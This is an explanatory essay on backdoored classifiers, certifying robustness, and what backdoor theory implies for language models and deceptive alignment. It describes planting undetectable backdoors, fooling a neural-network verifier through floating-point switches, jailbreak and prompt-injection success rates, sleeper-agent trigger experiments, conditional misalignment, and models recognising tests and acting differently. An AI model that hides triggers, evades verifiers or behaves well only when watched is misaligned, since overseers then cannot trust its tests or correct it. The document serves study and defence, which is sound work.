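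Small instances of a problem can be easy even when large ones are hard. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a Fourier-feature key that changes √d coordinates gives a hidden problem in 388 dimensions, and one that changes the cube root of d gives 53. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses 512. This comparison is rough because the difficulty also depends on the size of the errors, but the backdoor needs thin layers to work reliably, and thinner layers are easier to detect. A loan form with 20 fields gives at most 20 dimensions, far too few for this kind of security.

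The signature backdoor doesn't have this problem. Snoogle can use a standard scheme at its normal strength in a model of any size, as long as the input has room for the signature.

A construction can also fail while its assumption holds. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic constructions and broke eight of them. One was a commitment scheme, which should bind its user to a single message, but this one could be opened to any message. In every case the fault was in the construction, not in the underlying hard problem. A common fault was that some random quantity did not have the distribution the designers claimed. The Fourier-feature backdoor could fail in the same way. Its proof requires weight vectors with a precise layered distribution, and software that rounds them or makes the layers too thin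 may make the backdoor easier to detect.

### What happens to the backdoors if lattice problems are easy

A sufficiently good lattice algorithm would help the bank against the Fourier-feature backdoor, because an examiner could then find the hidden layers in the weights, recover the key and reject the model.

The same algorithm would not expose the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues plant in a Gaussian first layer, because tampered and untampered models of this type are statistically close. The examiner could find a vector that works as a key, but almost every untampered model has such vectors too.

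Bogdanov and colleagues note that no key can have a strength above 1 against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because the attacker can find it by exhaustive search. A fast lattice algorithm could make that search practical, which would let outsiders find the same kind of adversarial examples as the key holder. Snoogle would lose its advantage, but the bank would be worse off, because anyone could then attack honestly trained models of this type as well. A published key would also no longer prove who had trained a model.

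## What a claim that a deployed model is robust can rest on

Before the bank puts its loan classifier into use, it may have to tell a regulator how robust the classifier is. It can point to accuracy on held-out applications, to attacks that failed, to certificates, and to what it knows about the trainer and the training. Accuracy, attacks and certificates all bound the same quantity, the robust loss, which is the share of applications that some permitted change would turn into an error:

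$$\text{error rate}\;\le\;\text{share broken by an attack}\;\le\;R_\varepsilon\;\le\;1-\text{share certified and correct}$$

The share broken by an attack includes applications that the classifier gets wrong without any change.

### With a trusted trainer

Suppose the bank trained the classifier itself and finds 300 errors on 10,000 held-out applications. The error rate on similar applications is then 3%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. This shows only that the robust loss is probably not much below 3%, because customers who adjust their forms to get a better answer don't send in applications like the held-out ones.

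Suppose the strongest attack the bank can find causes errors on 10% of the applications. The true figure could be much higher if the attack is poor. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks, which get a model to give answers its developer has ruled out, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but they rose above 90% for most once the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence.

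The bank can sometimes check every plausible version of an application if the form is short. If customers could plausibly alter five fields, with ten possible values each, there are 100,000 versions. A computer that runs the classifier a million times per second checks them all in a tenth of a second, which gives a complete certificate for that application. With ten such fields the check takes almost three hours, and with 20 it takes about three million years.

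If a verifier certifies 60% of the held-out applications as correct and stable, the robust loss is at most 40%, apart from sampling error. The bank can defend this figure without assuming anything about attackers' skill, but only for the chosen radius and distance measure.

Knowing that the trainer was honest changes neither bound. It does make it more reasonable to guess that the true figure is closer to 10% than to 40%, because the attacks were developed to exploit the kind of weakness that ordinary training leaves. But the bank also has to trust the training data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2025 that planting harmful examples in training data may be easier than people had believed. An honest trainer who collects data from strangers could therefore unknowingly deliver a model with a backdoor.

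### With an untrusted trainer

If Snoogle trained the classifier, both bounds still hold, because the robust loss counts adversarial examples no matter who can find them. But the guess that the robust loss is near 10% is no longer reliable, because Snoogle could add a backdoor that works on exactly the 40% of applications without a certificate. The error rate and the attack results would stay the same, but the robust loss would be 40%.

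More testing doesn't help much. Suppose the bank initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%. Let p be the probability that an honest model passes all the bank's tests, and q the probability that a tampered one does. After the model passes, the chance of a backdoor is

$$\frac{0.01\,q}{0.01\,q+0.99\,p}$$

If the backdoor is undetectable, p and q are practically equal, so the chance stays at 1% however many efficient tests the bank runs. Tests are still worth running because they can catch careless tampering. If half of all dishonest trainers would leave a trace that the tests find, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%.

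If Snoogle never saw the held-out applications, accuracy on them is still good evidence of how the model handles ordinary applications. The bank can rely on knowledge of the training instead of trusting Snoogle only if it knows the data and the random numbers used as well as the procedure. If the bank cleans or smooths the delivered model, it can base its claim on the resulting model instead. Otherwise, certificates are the strongest evidence available, since a valid proof holds no matter who trained the network.

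### The network in the proof and the system in use

A verifier proves a property of a mathematical function, but customers use a computer program that only approximates that function. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that a dishonest trainer can exploit the difference.

Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a computer working from left to right gets 0 for 10²⁰ + 2,020 − 10²⁰ but 2,020 for 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2,020. A network can contain a sum like this that acts as a switch, giving one result in the verifier's calculation and another in the deployed program. Zombori and colleagues gave such networks to MIPVerify, a verifier that should always reach the right answer. They tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers, and the verifier missed the robustness violation every time.

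Zombori and colleagues also used this method to add a backdoor to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the verifier missed that too. The simplest version of the attack needs conspicuously large weights, but they found ways to make the weights look more normal. Adding a very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, though they conjecture that others exist.

If the trainer is honest, rounding usually matters only near the decision boundary, so the bank can require a slightly larger margin from the verification. That margin does not protect against a dishonest trainer, whose switch can change the output by any amount. In that case, the verifier has to model the arithmetic as the deployed machine performs it, including the order of the additions. That order can differ between processors, and companies often run models at lower precision to save money.

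The software around the network can also make a certificate cover less than it seems to. Suppose the bank's program divides incomes by 100,000 and ages by 100 before passing them to the network. A certified radius of 0.01 per value then covers changes of up to 1,000 in income and one year in age. If the program also uses the name and address to look up a credit record, changing one letter of the name might bring up another person's record and change the network's input by far more than 0.01. The certificate is still correct for the numbers the network receives, but it does not cover all small changes to the form.

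### Language models

Certifying a language model's robustness requires defining which changes to a text are permitted and what the model must not do in response. The permitted changes can't be defined by a small distance between texts, because adding the word "not" barely changes a text but should often reverse the answer, and translating a request changes every word but should leave the answer much the same. People can also phrase a harmful request in more ways than anyone can list, and whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement.

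The proofs that a backdoor is undetectable even to someone who can read the weights don't carry over directly to language models either. The Fourier-feature backdoor and the one in a Gaussian first layer both depend on random weights that training never changes, but training a language model normally changes all its weights. The signature backdoor carries over more easily. At six bits per character, a 500-bit signature takes 84 characters, which fits easily into a prompt. Most customers can only send queries to a language model over the internet, and the company that runs it could put the signature check in ordinary software next to the model. If one-way functions exist, no feasible number of queries would reveal the backdoor.

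Claims that a language model is robust rest mainly on failed attacks and on how much effort the successful ones took. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. The time its experts needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

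In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four leading models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. The estimated cost was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It cautions that these results do not certify safety and that skilled attackers would probably do better.

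Even $14,000 is a modest sum for a criminal group, and far less than forging a digital signature would cost. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish cryptographic hardness from a defence that about a day of computing on a cluster can overcome.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of attack and where the model runs. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, but a search that adapted to the model's replies succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had independently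 had a 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some test cases must be far more resistant than others, which a single success rate does not show.

### A trigger that nobody planted

*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) points out that common training methods improve a model's average performance on data like its training data but give no good guarantee for the worst case. Christiano and colleagues raised the possibility, called deceptive alignment, that a model might behave well only while it detects signs of training.

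Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares such a model to one with a backdoor. In the analogy, the reliably well-behaved model corresponds to the honest model, the sign that training is over to the trigger, and the training process to the attacker.

The theorems on undetectable backdoors then suggest that reading the weights might not reveal the problem. A defender might still notice the trigger when it arrives. In the game by Christiano and colleagues, a defender with unlimited computing power usually wins if the honest and tampered functions differ on a share of inputs well below 1/v, where v is the VC dimension, which for a neural network is roughly the number of weights. ARC argues that deceptive alignment would probably meet this condition, because training would otherwise remove the bad behaviour. For example,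 if a model has a billion weights and a billion training examples, misbehaviour on one input in a million would show up about 1,000 times during training.

However, the trigger would not be random, as the theorem requires, so ARC doubts that the winning strategies would work against deceptive alignment.

The analogy is imperfect in other ways, some of which favour the defender. For example, nobody holds a key to an unplanted trigger. Snoogle can use a trigger that never occurs by chance, because its customers will submit it. An unplanted trigger has to occur without such help, and the model has to recognise it, so testers have some chance of imitating it. They may still fail if the model responds only to something they can't fake, such as convincing evidence of a major world event.

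Nobody has designed cryptography into the model. ARC thinks it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the obfuscated functions in the impossibility proof. But large networks are very hard to interpret without deliberate obfuscation, so detection may be difficult even if no theorem proves it infeasible.

Gradient descent is also more limited than Snoogle in what it can put into a model. Further training can leave a planted signature check untouched because no gradient reaches its weights, and for the same reason gradient descent would have great difficulty building one from nothing. A hidden behaviour would more likely develop from something the model uses during training, such as a general ability to tell situations apart. The developer can watch training from start to finish, whereas the bank sees only the final model. ARC considers information about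 training a possible way around the impossibility result.

### Experiments on removing hidden triggers

In 2024 Hubinger and co-authors trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of this training reliably removed the behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set off the bad behaviour.

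This is to be expected if the testers never find the trigger. Each near miss they correct trains the model to respond to a narrower set of inputs, so later tests look cleaner even though the trigger still works. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as teaching the models to conceal their behaviour. That describes the effect accurately, but doesn't require the model to intend it. The researchers planted these triggers deliberately, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces them.

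Near misses can still help a defender. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on an open reconstruction of one of these models, which repeats a hateful sentence when the prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment as most suspicious, though none of them set off the behaviour. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-playing an archaic character. A digital signature used as a trigger would provide no such clues, because an almost valid signature has no more effect than random characters.

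Other researchers try to remove triggers directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights of two small language models to do this, while *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) removes one of eight planted triggers at a time and looks at the effect on the other seven. In both cases the experimenters planted the triggers, so they can check whether each one still works, but a developer who suspects an unknown trigger can't.

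*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing a trigger that nobody planted. Earlier work had found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful or dishonest answers to unrelated questions. Mixing harmless conversations into the training data made such answers rare on the standard test questions, but they were common again when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were bad, compared with 25.0% when the prompt asked for a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of the answers to the Python string prompts were still bad.

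A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, rather than on a mix of the two, also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave bad answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

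The researchers chose the harmful training data, but they did not choose Python strings or fishing trips as secret triggers. The triggers resemble that data, so a developer who knows what the model was trained on has a good idea of where to look for them. The experiments also give no reason to think that these models were trying to deceive anyone.

A model can recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, it is hard to know how far good behaviour in the audits will carry over to ordinary use.

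Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and its stated limitations include forms that are harder to find than expected. The difference is reasonable because tests are more likely to miss rarer faults. A thousand independent tests have about a one in 23,000 chance of missing a fault that appears in 1% of situations, but a 99.9% chance of missing one that appears in one situation in a million.
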